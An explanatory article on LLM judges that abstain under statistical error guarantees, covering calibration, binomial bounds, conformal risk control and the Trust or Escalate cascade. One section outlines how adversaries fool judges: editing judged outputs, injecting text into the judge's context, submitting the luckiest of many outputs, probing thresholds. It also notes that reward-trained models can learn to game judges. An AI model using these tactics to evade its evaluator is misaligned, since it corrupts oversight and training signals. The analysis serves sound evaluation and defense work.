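# LLM judges that can abstain: their error guarantees, and how judges are tested under attack

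## What it means for a judge to abstain with a guarantee

An LLM judge is a large language model that evaluates the output of another system, usually another language model. Developers use judges where human assessment would be too slow or too costly: to rank chatbots, filter data, supply the reward signal in training and check answers for harmful content. Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues (2026), in *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge*, a review of 45 studies, write the judge as a function

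$$R = P_\theta(X, C).$$

X is the item or items being judged. C is the evaluation context, which can include instructions, criteria, worked examples and earlier conversation. θ stands for the model's parameters and R for the verdict. The judge gives a single item a score or a label such as "safe" or "harmful", picks the better of two items, and ranks three or more.

Researchers test a judge by comparing its verdicts with reference labels, usually one person's choice or the choice of a majority. This is called meta-evaluation. A pairwise choice or safety label counts as right if it matches the reference label, and a score counts as right if it falls within a chosen distance of the reference score. The guarantees discussed below therefore cover only agreement with whoever supplied the labels.

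An LLM judge can abstain from ruling on a case, which leaves the case open or passes it to a stronger judge, a tool or a human (escalation). Several methods published since 2024 choose when to abstain so that the error rate among the remaining verdicts stays below a level the user sets. The statistical techniques behind them predate LLM judges and come mostly from work on image classifiers.

### Why stated confidence is not enough

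LLM judges tend to be overconfident, which is a problem for the obvious rule of keeping a verdict when the judge is confident in it. This is true of both common measures of confidence: the probability the model assigns to its chosen answer (predictive probability) and the figure it gives when asked how sure it is (verbalized confidence). *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that models such as GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 placed most of their verdicts between 90% and 100% confidence, with accuracy well below that. The usual measure of this gap is the expected calibration error, which groups verdicts into bins by confidence and averages the difference between each bin's confidence and its accuracy. The error was 39 to 47 percentage points for GPT-4o and 65 to 74 for the smaller Mistral-Nemo, depending on how the researchers extracted the confidence.

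Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, measured the same thing on AlpacaEval, a set of paired chatbot answers with human preferences. GPT-4-turbo matched the human preference on 72.4% of pairs, and its calibration error was about 22 points by either measure. It was a strong judge for its time, roughly as accurate as a single human annotator, but its confidence was a poor indicator of when it was wrong.

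Inflated confidence would be harmless if it were inflated evenly, because one could set the cut-off higher. But abstention needs right verdicts to carry higher confidence than wrong ones. The AUROC measures this as the chance that a randomly drawn right verdict has a higher confidence than a randomly drawn wrong one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. *SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) reports the AUROC of verbalized confidence for four open-weight judges on three benchmarks, and every value is between 0.45 and 0.50. A judge with 70 billion parameters was more accurate than one with 7 billion on all three benchmarks, but its confidence ranked verdicts no better.

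A judge's confidence can be well calibrated yet useless for telling its correct verdicts from its wrong ones. A judge that is right 87% of the time and reports 87% confidence in every verdict is perfectly calibrated, but no confidence cut-off can separate its good verdicts from its bad ones. On the RewardBench benchmark, the verbalized confidence of Llama-3.1-70B had the lowest calibration error of the four measures compared (about 6 points), but its AUROC was 0.485, no better than chance. Predictive probability ranked verdicts better in the same tests, with an AUROC of 0.66 to 0.80, which makes it usable, though it still ranks many wrong verdicts above correct ones.

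Badshah and colleagues tested a rule that takes a judge's predictive probability at face value. For a 10% error target, the rule accepts any verdict with a probability above 90%. In 11 of 12 combinations of judge and benchmark, more than 10% of the accepted verdicts were wrong. In the worst combination, Qwen2.5-7B on MT-Bench, the rule accepted verdicts in 91% of cases, and 25.1% of those verdicts were wrong, compared with 26.9% when the judge never abstained.

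These figures are all for models released between 2023 and 2025, and newer judges may do better or worse. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) treats measuring a judge's confidence as a separate problem from measuring its agreement with humans. This seems right, because a judge's leaderboard accuracy does not show how reliable its confidence is.

### From a threshold to a selective judge

*Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) describes a way to let a deep network abstain. Classifiers with a reject option were then about sixty years old, but nobody had worked the idea out for deep networks. The method takes a trained classifier f and any confidence score c, and adds a threshold λ. If c(x) is at least λ, the system returns f(x); otherwise it returns "don't know". The method only requires that cases can be sorted by c, so c need not be calibrated.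 The threshold is set using a calibration set, a collection of cases with reference labels.

With y for the reference label, three quantities describe such a selective judge:

$$\text{coverage}(\lambda) = P\big(c(x) \ge \lambda\big)$$

$$\text{accepted error rate}(\lambda) = P\big(f(x) \ne y \mid c(x) \ge \lambda\big)$$

$$\text{joint error rate}(\lambda) = P\big(f(x) \ne y \text{ and } c(x) \ge \lambda\big)$$

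Coverage is the share of cases on which the system accepts a verdict. The accepted error rate is the share of accepted verdicts that disagree with the reference label. The joint error rate is the number of these errors divided by the number of all cases, including abstentions, so it equals coverage times the accepted error rate.

A poor confidence score does not invalidate the guarantee, but it reduces coverage, because the threshold has to rise until few verdicts are left. If the score is bad enough, no threshold works and the judge abstains on everything. In image classification, the scores were good enough for Geifman and El-Yaniv to guarantee, with probability 99.9%, an error of at most 2% on ImageNet while answering almost 60% of the cases (counting a prediction as right if the true class was among the top five). Judging open-ended text is harder, and the confidence scores are less informative.

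### Three promises under one name

Suppose a user sets a target error α of 10%. A paper's claim that its method guarantees this target can mean at least three things.

It can be a **high-probability bound on the accepted error rate**. The threshold depends on the calibration set, which is a random sample, and a lucky sample can make a bad threshold look good. So the user also names a failure probability δ, and the method ensures that

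$$P_{\text{calibration}}\big(\text{accepted error rate}(\hat\lambda) \le \alpha\big) \ge 1 - \delta,$$

where λ̂ is the chosen threshold. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, define risk control in this form, and Jung and colleagues brought it to LLM judges. With δ = 0.10, at least nine calibration sets in ten yield a threshold that meets the target. How badly the tenth may miss is left open.

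The guarantee can be an **average bound on the accepted error rate**. The expected number of wrong accepted verdicts, divided by the expected number of accepted verdicts, is then at most α, with both expectations taken over calibration sets as well as future cases. SCOPE gives this guarantee. Suppose one calibration set leads to an accepted error rate of 5% and another to 15%. If the two thresholds accept equally many cases, the average is 10%, so the guarantee holds at α = 10%. But a user has only one calibration set, and if it is the second, their accepted error rate is 15%. An average bound does usually let more verdicts through.

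Neither of these guarantees implies the other at the same α. In the worst case, a high-probability bound with α = δ = 0.10 allows an average error rate near 19%. This happens when nine tenths of the calibration sets give an error rate of 10% and the remaining tenth give a threshold at which every accepted verdict is wrong.

Or the paper may offer a **bound on the joint error rate**, the share of all cases that the judge accepts and gets wrong, again on average. This is by far the weakest of these guarantees for anyone who has to act on a verdict. Suppose the joint error rate is 5% and the coverage is 25%. Out of 1,000 cases, the judge accepts 250 and gets 50 of those wrong, so one accepted verdict in five is false. At a coverage of 5%, all the accepted verdicts could be wrong without breaking the bound. The joint rate is useful when the abstained cases go to a human who always decides correctly,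 because it is then the error rate of the whole pipeline.

Papers use the names of these guarantees loosely. Badshah and colleagues say their average bound controls the "false discovery rate". *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) also claims a false discovery rate guarantee, but derives it from a Clopper-Pearson bound, which is used for the high-probability guarantee. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) uses "conformal risk control" for a rule with a Clopper-Pearson bound and a δ, although conformal risk control proper has no δ and bounds an expected loss. *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2026) is more exact, noting that conformal risk control covers only a "non-selective expected loss", meaning a loss over all cases. It helps to ignore the label and check whether a δ appears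 and whether the mistakes are divided by the accepted cases or by all of them.

### The exact binomial bound

The high-probability guarantee uses standard statistics to account for the gap between the observed error rate and the true one. If a threshold accepts 100 calibration verdicts and 9 are wrong, the observed rate is below 10%, but the true rate could easily be 12%. Jung and colleagues tested a rule that ignores this gap and picks the lowest threshold with an observed error rate below the target. With GPT-4-turbo judging paired summaries and a 10% target, the accepted verdicts met the target in only 47.5% of 1,000 random splits of the data.

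To do better, fix one threshold in advance. Let n be the number of calibration verdicts that it accepts, k the number of those that are wrong, and p the true accepted error rate, which nobody knows. The count n is itself random, but this does no harm: given which cases the threshold accepts, each accepted verdict is still wrong independently with the same probability p. The number of errors K therefore follows a binomial distribution, and the chance of seeing k errors or fewer is

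$$P(K \le k \mid p) = \sum_{j=0}^{k} \binom{n}{j} p^j (1-p)^{n-j}.$$

This chance falls as p rises, since a worse judge is less likely to make so few mistakes. The upper bound p⁺ is the value of p at which the chance equals δ. At any larger error rate, the observed count or a lower one would have probability less than δ. The bound is therefore below the true error rate only when the count lands in a lower tail of its true distribution that has probability at most δ. Geifman and El-Yaniv use this bound because it is the tightest available for a single classifier. General-purpose inequalities such as Hoeffding's approximate it and are looser.

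A threshold passes if p⁺ ≤ α. Equivalently, it passes if a judge with a true error rate of exactly α would make k or fewer errors with probability at most δ. With α = 0.10, δ = 0.10 and 100 accepted calibration verdicts, a threshold with five errors passes, because a judge with a 10% error rate would make five or fewer only 5.8% of the time. The bound p⁺ is then about 9.1%. A threshold with six errors fails even though its observed error rate is only 6%, because the probability rises to 11.7% and the bound to about 10.3%.

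With no errors at all the sum shrinks to one term, and the condition becomes

$$(1-\alpha)^n \le \delta, \quad\text{so}\quad n \ge \frac{\ln \delta}{\ln(1-\alpha)}.$$

For δ = 0.10, that means at least 22 accepted verdicts for a target of 10%, 45 for 5% and 230 for 1%, all without a mistake. At a coverage of 25%, getting 230 accepted verdicts takes about 920 labelled cases. Even a judge with a true error rate of 0.5% on accepted verdicts, half the 1% target, fails this test about 68% of the time because it makes at least one mistake in 230 verdicts. Jung and colleagues calibrate on 500 cases or fewer, which is plenty for targets of 10% to 20% but far too few for most uses that need an error rate below 1%.

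### Trying many thresholds

Nobody knows in advance which threshold to test, but trying many and keeping the one with the highest coverage among those that pass invalidates the calculation. Each threshold that is slightly too lenient has up to a 10% chance of passing by luck. If someone tested ten such thresholds, each on fresh data, the probability that at least one passed could be as high as 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. In practice, all the thresholds share one calibration set, so their results are correlated and the probability is lower, but it can still exceed the δ that the user agreed to.

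A crude remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides δ by the number of thresholds and holds each one to the stricter level. Geifman and El-Yaniv use a version of it in which they find the threshold by binary search and divide δ by the number of steps, only about log₂ m for m calibration cases. *Decoupling Solving from Abstention* (2026), which deals with reasoning models that may decline to answer, divides δ over a fixed grid of thresholds. With α = δ = 0.10, a grid of ten thresholds needs 44 accepted cases, while a single threshold needs 22, as the table shows.

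| What the user tests | Level for each test | Errors allowed among 100 accepted verdicts | Accepted verdicts needed if none is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold | 0.10 | 5 | 22 |
| 10 thresholds, Bonferroni | 0.01 | 3 | 44 |
| 1,000 thresholds, Bonferroni | 0.0001 | 0 | 88 |

The last column grows slowly, but the third shows a more serious problem. A real judge makes some errors, and under a fine grid a handful is enough to fail every threshold.

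Fixed-sequence testing avoids dividing δ among the tests. The user orders the thresholds without looking at the calibration data, normally from the strictest to the most lenient, tests each at the full level δ, stops at the first failure, and uses the last threshold that passed. Even with hundreds of tests, the probability of certifying a bad threshold, meaning one whose true accepted error rate exceeds α, is at most δ. This is because the procedure can certify a bad threshold only if the first bad one in the order passes its test, which happens with probability at most δ.

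A poor choice of order does not break the guarantee, but it can make the result less useful. Going from strict to lenient is sensible because the error rate among accepted verdicts mostly rises as the threshold falls. But the strictest thresholds accept very few verdicts, perhaps fewer than 22, so they fail for lack of data and end the search before any threshold has passed. In their experiment on abstaining classifiers, Angelopoulos and colleagues leave out every threshold that accepts fewer than 25 calibration cases. Jung and colleagues use fixed-sequence testing for their judges and extend it to a cascade that sends doubtful cases to a stronger model.

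None of this covers choices outside the list. If a developer tries four prompts with each of three judge models on the same calibration set and reports the best result, they have run twelve searches, any of which could have passed by chance. *Decoupling Solving from Abstention* states that its certificate holds for one declared configuration and gives no joint guarantee across several.

### Conformal risk control

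Guarantees that hold on average come from a different tradition, conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and collaborators developed from the late 1990s. It turns the output of any model into a set of possible answers that contains the true one with a stated probability. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) extended the guarantee from missing the true answer to other kinds of loss.

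Let L_i(λ) be the loss on calibration case i at threshold λ, let B be the largest value a loss can take, and let R̂_n(λ) be the average loss over the n calibration cases. Larger values of λ are stricter. The method picks

$$\hat\lambda = \inf\Big\{\lambda : \frac{n}{n+1}\,\hat R_n(\lambda) + \frac{B}{n+1} \le \alpha\Big\},$$

the most lenient threshold at which the average loss would stay within α even if one more case arrived with the worst possible loss. The result is that the expected loss on the next case is at most α.

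If a judge's loss is 1 when a verdict is accepted and wrong, and 0 otherwise, the expected loss is the joint error rate. With 500 calibration cases and α = 0.05, the condition is (errors + 1)/501 ≤ 0.05, which allows 24 errors. If the threshold accepts 125 of the 500 cases, 24 errors would mean that 19% of the accepted verdicts are wrong. The guarantee is still valid, because it limits the joint error rate to 5%, not the error rate among accepted verdicts.

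The proof is short, and it shows what the method depends on. Imagine that the next case has already arrived with its label, so that there are n + 1 losses. Let λ′ be the most lenient threshold at which the average of all n + 1 is at most α. If the cases are interchangeable, the new one is equally likely to be any of the n + 1, so its expected loss at λ′ is just that average and cannot exceed α. The user cannot compute λ′, because the new label is missing. But the formula fills the gap with the worst value B, so λ̂ is always at least as strict as λ′. One step remains: the loss at the stricter threshold must be no larger than at λ′. That is true if the loss can only fall, or stay level, as the threshold rises. (The theorem also asks for a technical continuity condition, and for some threshold strict enough to keep every loss within α, which total abstention provides.)

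The last step fails without that one-way property. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that if the loss can move in both directions, the expected loss with the same procedure can be arbitrarily close to the maximum B, whatever α the user chose.

The joint error has the one-way property because raising the threshold can only remove mistakes from the count, but the accepted error rate can go up. Suppose a threshold accepts 100 verdicts, 10 of them wrong, and a slightly stricter one drops 20 right verdicts. The rate rises from 10% to 12.5%. In *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, Angelopoulos (2026) writes the accepted error rate as a loss on single cases. The loss is 1 for an accepted wrong verdict, 0 for an accepted right verdict and α for an abstention. If the expected loss is at most α, so is the accepted error rate. As the threshold rises, the loss on a case drops from 1 to α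 when a wrong verdict becomes an abstention, but rises from 0 to α when a right one does.

*Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) describes the two standard ways to make the loss monotone. The user can replace each case's loss with the largest value it takes at any stricter threshold, which preserves the guarantee for finite samples, or do the same to the average loss, which gives a guarantee only in the limit of large samples. The first method is useless for abstaining judges because it makes them abstain on every case. Each case's loss becomes at least α, because the stricter thresholds include ones at which the judge abstains on it. The average therefore cannot fall below α, and the added term B/(n + 1) pushes it above α.

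Angelopoulos's own solution is to ask how far the threshold moves when one case leaves the calibration set. If K is the largest such move, counted in positions along the list of cases sorted by confidence, then the accuracy of accepted verdicts is at least

$$1 - \alpha - \frac{2\max(\alpha, 1-\alpha)\,E[K]}{n+1}.$$

With α = 0.10 and 500 calibration cases, each position of expected movement weakens the guarantee by about 0.36 percentage points. K should be small when the confidence score ranks well, because the running error rate then crosses α once and moves away. It can be large when the error rate stays near α over a long stretch of the list. E[K] is unknown, and he suggests estimating it by resampling the calibration set. This is reasonable, but a strict guarantee would need a bound rather than an estimate.

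### Exchangeability, and who can break it

Everything above assumes that calibration cases and future cases are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them together would not change their joint distribution. Conformal risk control needs only this assumption. The binomial bound needs the slightly stronger assumption that cases are drawn independently from one distribution. A calibration set with ten answers to each of fifty prompts may violate it, because answers to the same prompt can be correlated.

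The guarantees are attractive because the assumption does not require a good judge. They hold even for a biased or mediocre one, though with lower coverage. But they can fail if a new population of users, a new model whose answers need judging, or an unannounced update to the judge makes the calibration set unrepresentative of its current judgments. The formulas will not detect this change.

Even without any change, the guarantee covers only the average error over all accepted cases. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control* reports that after a moderate shift in the mix of question groups, a single global threshold exceeded the error budget for at least one group in 47% of resampled trials. The problem is more serious for safety labels. Suppose 100 of 1,000 accepted verdicts concern harmful outputs. A judge that calls all 100 safe and gets the other 900 right has an error rate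 of 10% on accepted cases, which meets a 10% target.

An adversary is a special case of a changed population, and a bad one, because the change goes looking for the judge's mistakes. In the notation of Al Masoud and colleagues, adversaries differ first in what they can alter:

- **The judged output, X.** Someone writes or edits the answer so that the judge misreads it. A model that learns from a judge's rewards can end up doing this with no human intending it.
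- **The context, C.** The adversary gets text into the instructions, the worked examples or the conversation history that the judge reads alongside the answer.
- **The choice among many outputs.** The adversary edits nothing, but produces a large number of ordinary answers and submits the one that suits. If the judge wrongly accepts 2% of harmful answers, and its errors on different answers are independent, then among 100 attempts at least one gets through with probability 87%.

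The last of these is easy to overlook because only the selection is unusual. Each of the hundred answers might look like a typical member of the calibration set, and the judge errs on them at its measured rate.

Adversaries also differ in what they know. Some know nothing about the particular judge and rely on whatever tends to sway language models in general. Others have the judge's weights, can query it, or can guess which public model it is, so they can test their attacks before submitting one. An adversary who also knows the threshold can stop as soon as an attack produces a false verdict with confidence above it. Adversaries who can see whether the judge accepts or abstains can estimate the threshold through repeated queries.

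Exchangeability rules out an adaptive adversary, who picks inputs in response to how the calibrated judge behaves. An attacker's knowledge alone does not break the assumption. If the attacker behaved the same way while the user gathered the calibration set, their attacks would be part of the sampled population, and the threshold would allow for the damage. Badshah and colleagues list strategic behaviour among the things that may weaken their guarantee. How much it weakens depends on the share of accepted verdicts the adversary controls and how often an attack produces a verdict that is both wrong and confident.

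## Trust or Escalate: passing doubtful cases to a stronger judge

A judge that abstains leaves its user with undecided cases. *Trust or Escalate*, which Jung and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025, passes these cases through a series of increasingly strong judges. A small, cheap model judges each case first. If its confidence is below its threshold, a stronger model judges the case. If the last model also abstains, the case stays undecided or goes to a human. Each judge has its own threshold, and a single high-probability guarantee covers their combined verdicts.

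The method has two separate parts. Simulated Annotators, a new confidence score, mainly affects how many verdicts the judges can give. The guarantee comes from the second part, a procedure for calibrating several judges in turn.

### Simulated Annotators

Researchers who collect human judgments often ask several people about each case and trust the result if most of them agree. Simulated Annotators imitates this with a single model. The user takes K example cases labelled by each of N people and writes N prompts, each containing one person's K choices. The model then judges the new case once under every prompt. If p_j(y | x) is the probability it gives to answer y under person j's prompt, the confidence score is

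$$c(x) = \max_y \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} p_j(y \mid x),$$

and the verdict is the answer with the highest average. If five prompts give answer A probabilities of 0.99, 0.97, 0.95, 0.30 and 0.20, the verdict is A with a confidence of 0.68. The first prompt alone would have given 0.99. The average falls when the prompts disagree, so it reveals doubts that a single prompt would hide. But it cannot reveal a mistake that the model makes confidently under all five.

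With five prompts of five examples each, the score cut GPT-4-turbo's calibration error on AlpacaEval from 21.7 points to 9.5 and raised its AUROC from 0.642 to 0.723. Weaker judges gained more. For Mistral-7B, a small open-weight model, the error fell from 37.4 points to 7.5, and the AUROC rose from 0.457, slightly worse than chance, to 0.632. The verdicts also became more accurate, with Mistral-7B matching the human preference on 68.4% of pairs, up from 61.8%.

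To test whether these gains come from imitating people, Jung and colleagues tried two variants with GPT-4-turbo. One replaced every label in the examples with a coin flip. The other replaced each individual's label with the majority's, so the prompts differed only in which cases they contained. The table compares these on AlpacaEval and on TL;DR, a set of online posts with paired summaries.

| Confidence score (GPT-4-turbo) | AlpacaEval: calibration error | AlpacaEval: AUROC | TL;DR: calibration error | TL;DR: AUROC |
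|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive probability | 21.7 points | 0.642 | 19.6 points | 0.731 |
| Five prompts, coin-flip labels | 11.3 | 0.705 | 7.9 | 0.734 |
| Five prompts, majority labels | 10.6 | 0.718 | 6.2 | 0.755 |
| Five prompts, individual labels | 9.5 | 0.723 | 3.9 | 0.755 |

Most of the improvement in calibration remains when the labels are random. This may be because random labels contradict each other and make the model less confident overall, which reduces the error of an overconfident judge. Coverage depends more on ranking than on calibration, and random labels preserve most of the AUROC gain on AlpacaEval but almost none of it on TL;DR. Real labels therefore help, but imitating individual annotators adds very little to using the majority's labels. This is useful because many datasets have only one label per case.

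Scores that take more computation did no better. Semantic entropy, for example, measures how much the judge's reasoning differs in meaning across 20 written versions. With Mistral-7B, its AUROC was 0.572 on AlpacaEval and 0.650 on TL;DR, compared with 0.632 and 0.654 for Simulated Annotators.

### Calibrating several judges in turn

Calibration starts with the weakest judge and all the labelled cases. The user sets that judge's threshold by fixed-sequence testing with the exact binomial bound, as for a single judge, but divides the failure probability δ by the number of judges. The user then removes the cases this judge accepted, calibrates the next judge on the rest, and repeats the process for each stronger judge. Each judge is therefore calibrated on the kind of cases it will see in use, and later judges tend to see harder ones.

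Let M be the number of judges, and let R_i be the error rate of judge i's accepted verdicts on cases that all earlier judges declined:

$$R_i = P\big(f_i(x) \ne y \mid c_i(x) \ge \lambda_i,\; c_1(x) < \lambda_1, \ldots, c_{i-1}(x) < \lambda_{i-1}\big).$$

The accepted error rate of the whole cascade is a weighted average of these rates, with each judge weighted by its share of the accepted verdicts. An average cannot exceed its largest term, so the cascade misses the target only if at least one judge does. This gives

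$$P(R_{\text{cascade}} > \alpha) \;\le\; \sum_{i=1}^{M} P(R_i > \alpha) \;\le\; M \cdot \frac{\delta}{M} = \delta.$$

The sum comes from the union bound, under which the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. This is true however the events are related, so the judges' mistakes do not have to be independent. The proof also does not require the later judges to be better. If GPT-4 does badly on the leftover cases, it gets a stricter threshold and accepts fewer of them.

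This simple approach is somewhat conservative. If three judges give equal numbers of verdicts and have error rates of 12%, 6% and 6%, the cascade's error rate is 8%, which meets a 10% target. But the procedure is designed to exclude this case, because it holds each judge to 10% separately. Dividing δ among the judges also increases the evidence needed for each one. With δ = 0.10 and three judges, a threshold must accept at least 33 calibration verdicts without a mistake to pass a 10% target, compared with 22 for a judge working alone.

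### Results with GPT-4 as the last judge

The main experiments used a cascade of Mistral-7B, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4-turbo, with 500 calibration cases and δ = 0.10. Jung and colleagues repeated each experiment on 1,000 random splits into calibration and test cases, and counted how often the accepted verdicts in the test set reached the target agreement with the reference labels. Besides TL;DR, they used Chatbot Arena, which contains real users' conversations with pairs of chatbots, and Auto-J, a smaller benchmark that also allows ties and provided only 392 calibration cases.

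Each cell in the table gives the coverage, followed by the share of runs that met the target.

| Rule | TL;DR, target 90% | Chatbot Arena, target 85% | Auto-J, target 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 rules on every case | 100% / 0.0% | 100% / 0.0% | 100% / 0.0% |
| GPT-4, threshold equal to the target | 89.6% / 42.0% | 95.2% / 0.1% | 72.0% / 2.4% |
| Cascade, thresholds equal to the target | 64.6% / 0.0% | 79.7% / 0.3% | 84.4% / 0.8% |
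| GPT-4, observed error within the target | 57.7% / 47.5% | 60.9% / 54.4% | 42.9% / 56.5% |
| Cascade with the binomial bound | 55.7% / 90.8% | 63.2% / 91.0% | 42.6% / 90.2% |

The fourth row is the baseline without a confidence bound. It treats the observed error rate on the calibration set as the true error rate, and it misses the target in about half the runs. The cascade with the bound meets the target in about 90% of runs, with similar coverage.

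Coverage falls sharply as the target agreement rises. On TL;DR it was 77.9% for a target of 80%, 55.7% for 90% and 28.9% for 95%. Without abstaining, GPT-4 agreed with the human preference on a little under four fifths of the TL;DR pairs, so coverage is close to full only when the target is little higher than that.

On Chatbot Arena, Mistral-7B and GPT-3.5 settled about 52% of all cases between them, which left 48% for GPT-4. GPT-4 gave only 17.5% of the accepted verdicts because it abstained on many of the cases it received. Since it still had to judge those cases, the cascade cost 57% as much as running GPT-4 with the same five prompts on everything. It cost almost three times as much as running GPT-4 with a single prompt.

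A single prompt per judge works nearly as well. At the same target of 85%, it lowered coverage from 63.2% to 60.9% and reduced the cost to 66% of the cost of a single GPT-4 pass. Averaging over several simulated people, which gives the score its name, therefore added about two points of coverage but cost more than four times as much.

For a target of 80%, Jung and colleagues also tried a cascade without GPT-4, using Mistral-7B, Mixtral-8×7B and GPT-3.5 with one prompt each. It met the target in 90.8% of runs, with a coverage of 68.3%, and cost 12.6% as much as GPT-4. A cascade ending with GPT-4 had a coverage of 77.6% and cost 21.5% as much. These costs include only the model calls. If people have to label the remaining quarter or third of the cases, their time will probably cost more than the calls.

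### Which cases the judges decline

Sending a case to a human helps only if the human can settle it. Jung and colleagues collected three to five new human judgments on each of 600 Chatbot Arena cases and measured the share of annotators who agreed with the majority. At a target of 90%, this share averaged 0.902 on the cases the cascade accepted and 0.815 on those it declined (p < 10⁻⁸). The difference is larger than it looks, because even if three to five annotators chose at random, the majority would still have about 0.69 to 0.75 of the votes on average.

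The judges seem to decline cases that people find debatable. Trust or Escalate also tested whether abstention depends on surface features, such as how similar the two answers look. It found no significant difference between accepted and declined cases in the ratio of the answers' lengths or the overlap in their wording.

This also limits what escalation can achieve. Two people judging the same declined case are more likely than usual to disagree. A user who sends such cases to humans should therefore ask several of them, at least where the verdict matters.

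### A test with unfamiliar chatbots

A calibration set usually contains answers from existing chatbots, but the judge will later evaluate answers from new ones. To test this distribution shift, Jung and colleagues divided Chatbot Arena into two parts so that no chatbot had answers in both. They calibrated the cascade on one part and tested it on the other, again with 1,000 random splits.

With a 90% target, the cascade succeeded in 90.7% of runs and covered 31.8% of cases, compared with 48.1% when the calibration and test cases came from the same chatbots. With an 85% target, it succeeded in 91.0% of runs and covered 55.4% of cases instead of 63.2%. Jung and colleagues call this a small loss of coverage, which is fair for the lower targets, but at the 90% target, coverage fell by about a third.

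The result is encouraging because the theorem gives no guarantee once the distribution changes. But the change was mild. The prompts still came from the same platform, its users still supplied the reference labels, and the judges stayed the same. Most importantly, the test only divided the dataset by chatbot. Nobody had written or selected the unfamiliar chatbots' answers to mislead these judges, so the test does not imitate an attacker searching for the judges' mistakes.

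### Where the search begins

Jung and colleagues describe a threshold search that starts from the largest value, such as 0.999. Taken literally, this could often end the search at the first test for lack of data. Simulated Annotators gives a score that high only when all five prompts yield the same answer with probability close to 1. Fewer than 33 of the 500 calibration cases may well score that high, and a three-judge cascade needs at least 33 for a 10% target. The judge would then pass every case on.

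In practice, the search has to begin at a threshold that accepts at least a few dozen calibration cases. The guarantee still holds if the user fixes this starting threshold in advance, for example by looking at the confidence scores of a separate batch of cases, which need no labels. But if the user keeps moving the starting threshold until a test passes, the guarantee may no longer hold, because a lenient threshold then has several chances to pass by luck.

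The minimum number of cases also raises a question about the published results. For a target of 95%, each judge needs at least 67 accepted calibration verdicts with no mistakes, or 103 with one. At this target, Jung and colleagues report a coverage of 28.9% on TL;DR. Mistral-7B decided 14.5% of all cases, GPT-3.5 decided 7.0% and GPT-4 decided 7.4%. In a calibration set of 500, these shares correspond to averages of about 73, 35 and 37 accepted cases. The averages for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are below 67, so these two judges could have passed in at most about half the runs, and then only with almost no mistakes.

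Judges with such a record should usually be right well over 95% of the time on new cases. The reported average was 95.6%, and a judge with that accuracy would get 67 verdicts in a row right only about 5% of the time. The success rates in the table are also surprisingly close to the theorem's minimum of 90%. The cautious steps in the cascade should push them higher, but they were between 90.2% and 91.0% on all three datasets.

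The experiments may have used a less strict rule than the paper describes, or more calibration data. Neither would affect the theorem, whose validity depends only on its proof. But someone who applies the published rule to 500 labelled cases will probably get higher agreement and lower coverage than the paper reports.

### One calibration set for three judges

The proof for the cascade applies the single-judge theorem to the cases left over from the previous judge, as if they were a fresh sample. They are not quite fresh, because the labels of the same 500 cases determined the first judge's threshold, which decides which cases are left over. Jung and colleagues do not address this reuse.

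The problem is probably small, because the search runs from strict to lenient thresholds, so where it stops depends only on cases that score at or above the threshold that failed. Cases with lower scores did not affect the decision and are still a random sample of such cases. The only leftover cases that did affect it lie between the last threshold that passed and the one that failed. If the thresholds are close together, there will be few of these.

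Any effect of those few cases is also likely to be in the safe direction. They include a disproportionate number of the first judge's mistakes, since mistakes make a threshold fail. If the second judge tends to find the same cases difficult, its record will look slightly worse than it should, and its threshold will be slightly too strict. This is a reason to expect little harm, but not a proof. A user who needs the full guarantee can give each judge its own calibration cases, though dividing 500 labels among three judges leaves only about 167 for each.

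### Whether confidence has to track error

Jung and colleagues justify fixed-sequence testing on the grounds that the error rate tends to rise as the threshold falls. Jin, Tao and colleagues reply in *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement* (ICML 2026) that this often fails in practice. When Llama3-8B judged Chatbot Arena, for instance, they found that raising the threshold on Simulated Annotators did not always raise the agreement of the accepted verdicts. They conclude that the method has a structural weakness.

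The observation is sound, but the guarantee does not depend on the property, because fixed-sequence testing is valid for any order of thresholds that the user fixes beforehand. This is hard to see from Jung and colleagues' proof, which derives the bound for a single fixed threshold and then inserts the threshold chosen from the data. They leave out the fixed-sequence argument needed for that last step. Jin and colleagues repeat the proof in their appendix, also without using the property.

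A confidence score that tracks error badly reduces coverage. Suppose the true error rate among accepted cases is 5% at a strict threshold, 12% at a middle one and 9% at a lenient one, and the target is at most 10%. The search will very probably stop at the middle threshold and never reach the lenient one, which would have met the target and accepted more cases.

### A learned confidence score

Jin and colleagues try to improve the ranking itself. Their method uses the same labelled examples as Simulated Annotators but runs the judge with every possible selection of one person's examples, from each one alone to all five together. Five examples allow 31 selections, so five people give 155 prompts per case, compared with five for Simulated Annotators. A small neural network combines the 155 resulting probabilities into one confidence score.

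The network learns from pairs of verdicts, one that matched the human preference and one that did not. It should give the matching verdict a score higher by at least a margin γ. If m is the number of training pairs, the theory bounds the network's misranking rate, meaning the chance that it puts a new pair in the wrong order:

$$\text{misranking rate} \;\le\; \text{share of training pairs that miss the margin} \;+\; O\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{\Phi + \ln(3m/\delta')}{\gamma^2\,(m-1)}}\right).$$

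Φ measures the size of the network's weights, and δ′ is the allowed chance that the bound fails. A larger margin makes the second term smaller, because a small change to the weights is then less likely to reverse the order of a pair. But it makes the first term larger, because fewer pairs meet the margin. The best margin depends on the data, so the method adjusts γ during training. For Mistral-7B, γ grew from about 0.01 to 0.06 on Chatbot Arena, but only to 0.025 on the noisier HH-RLHF, a set of paired chatbot answers with human preferences about helpfulness and harm.

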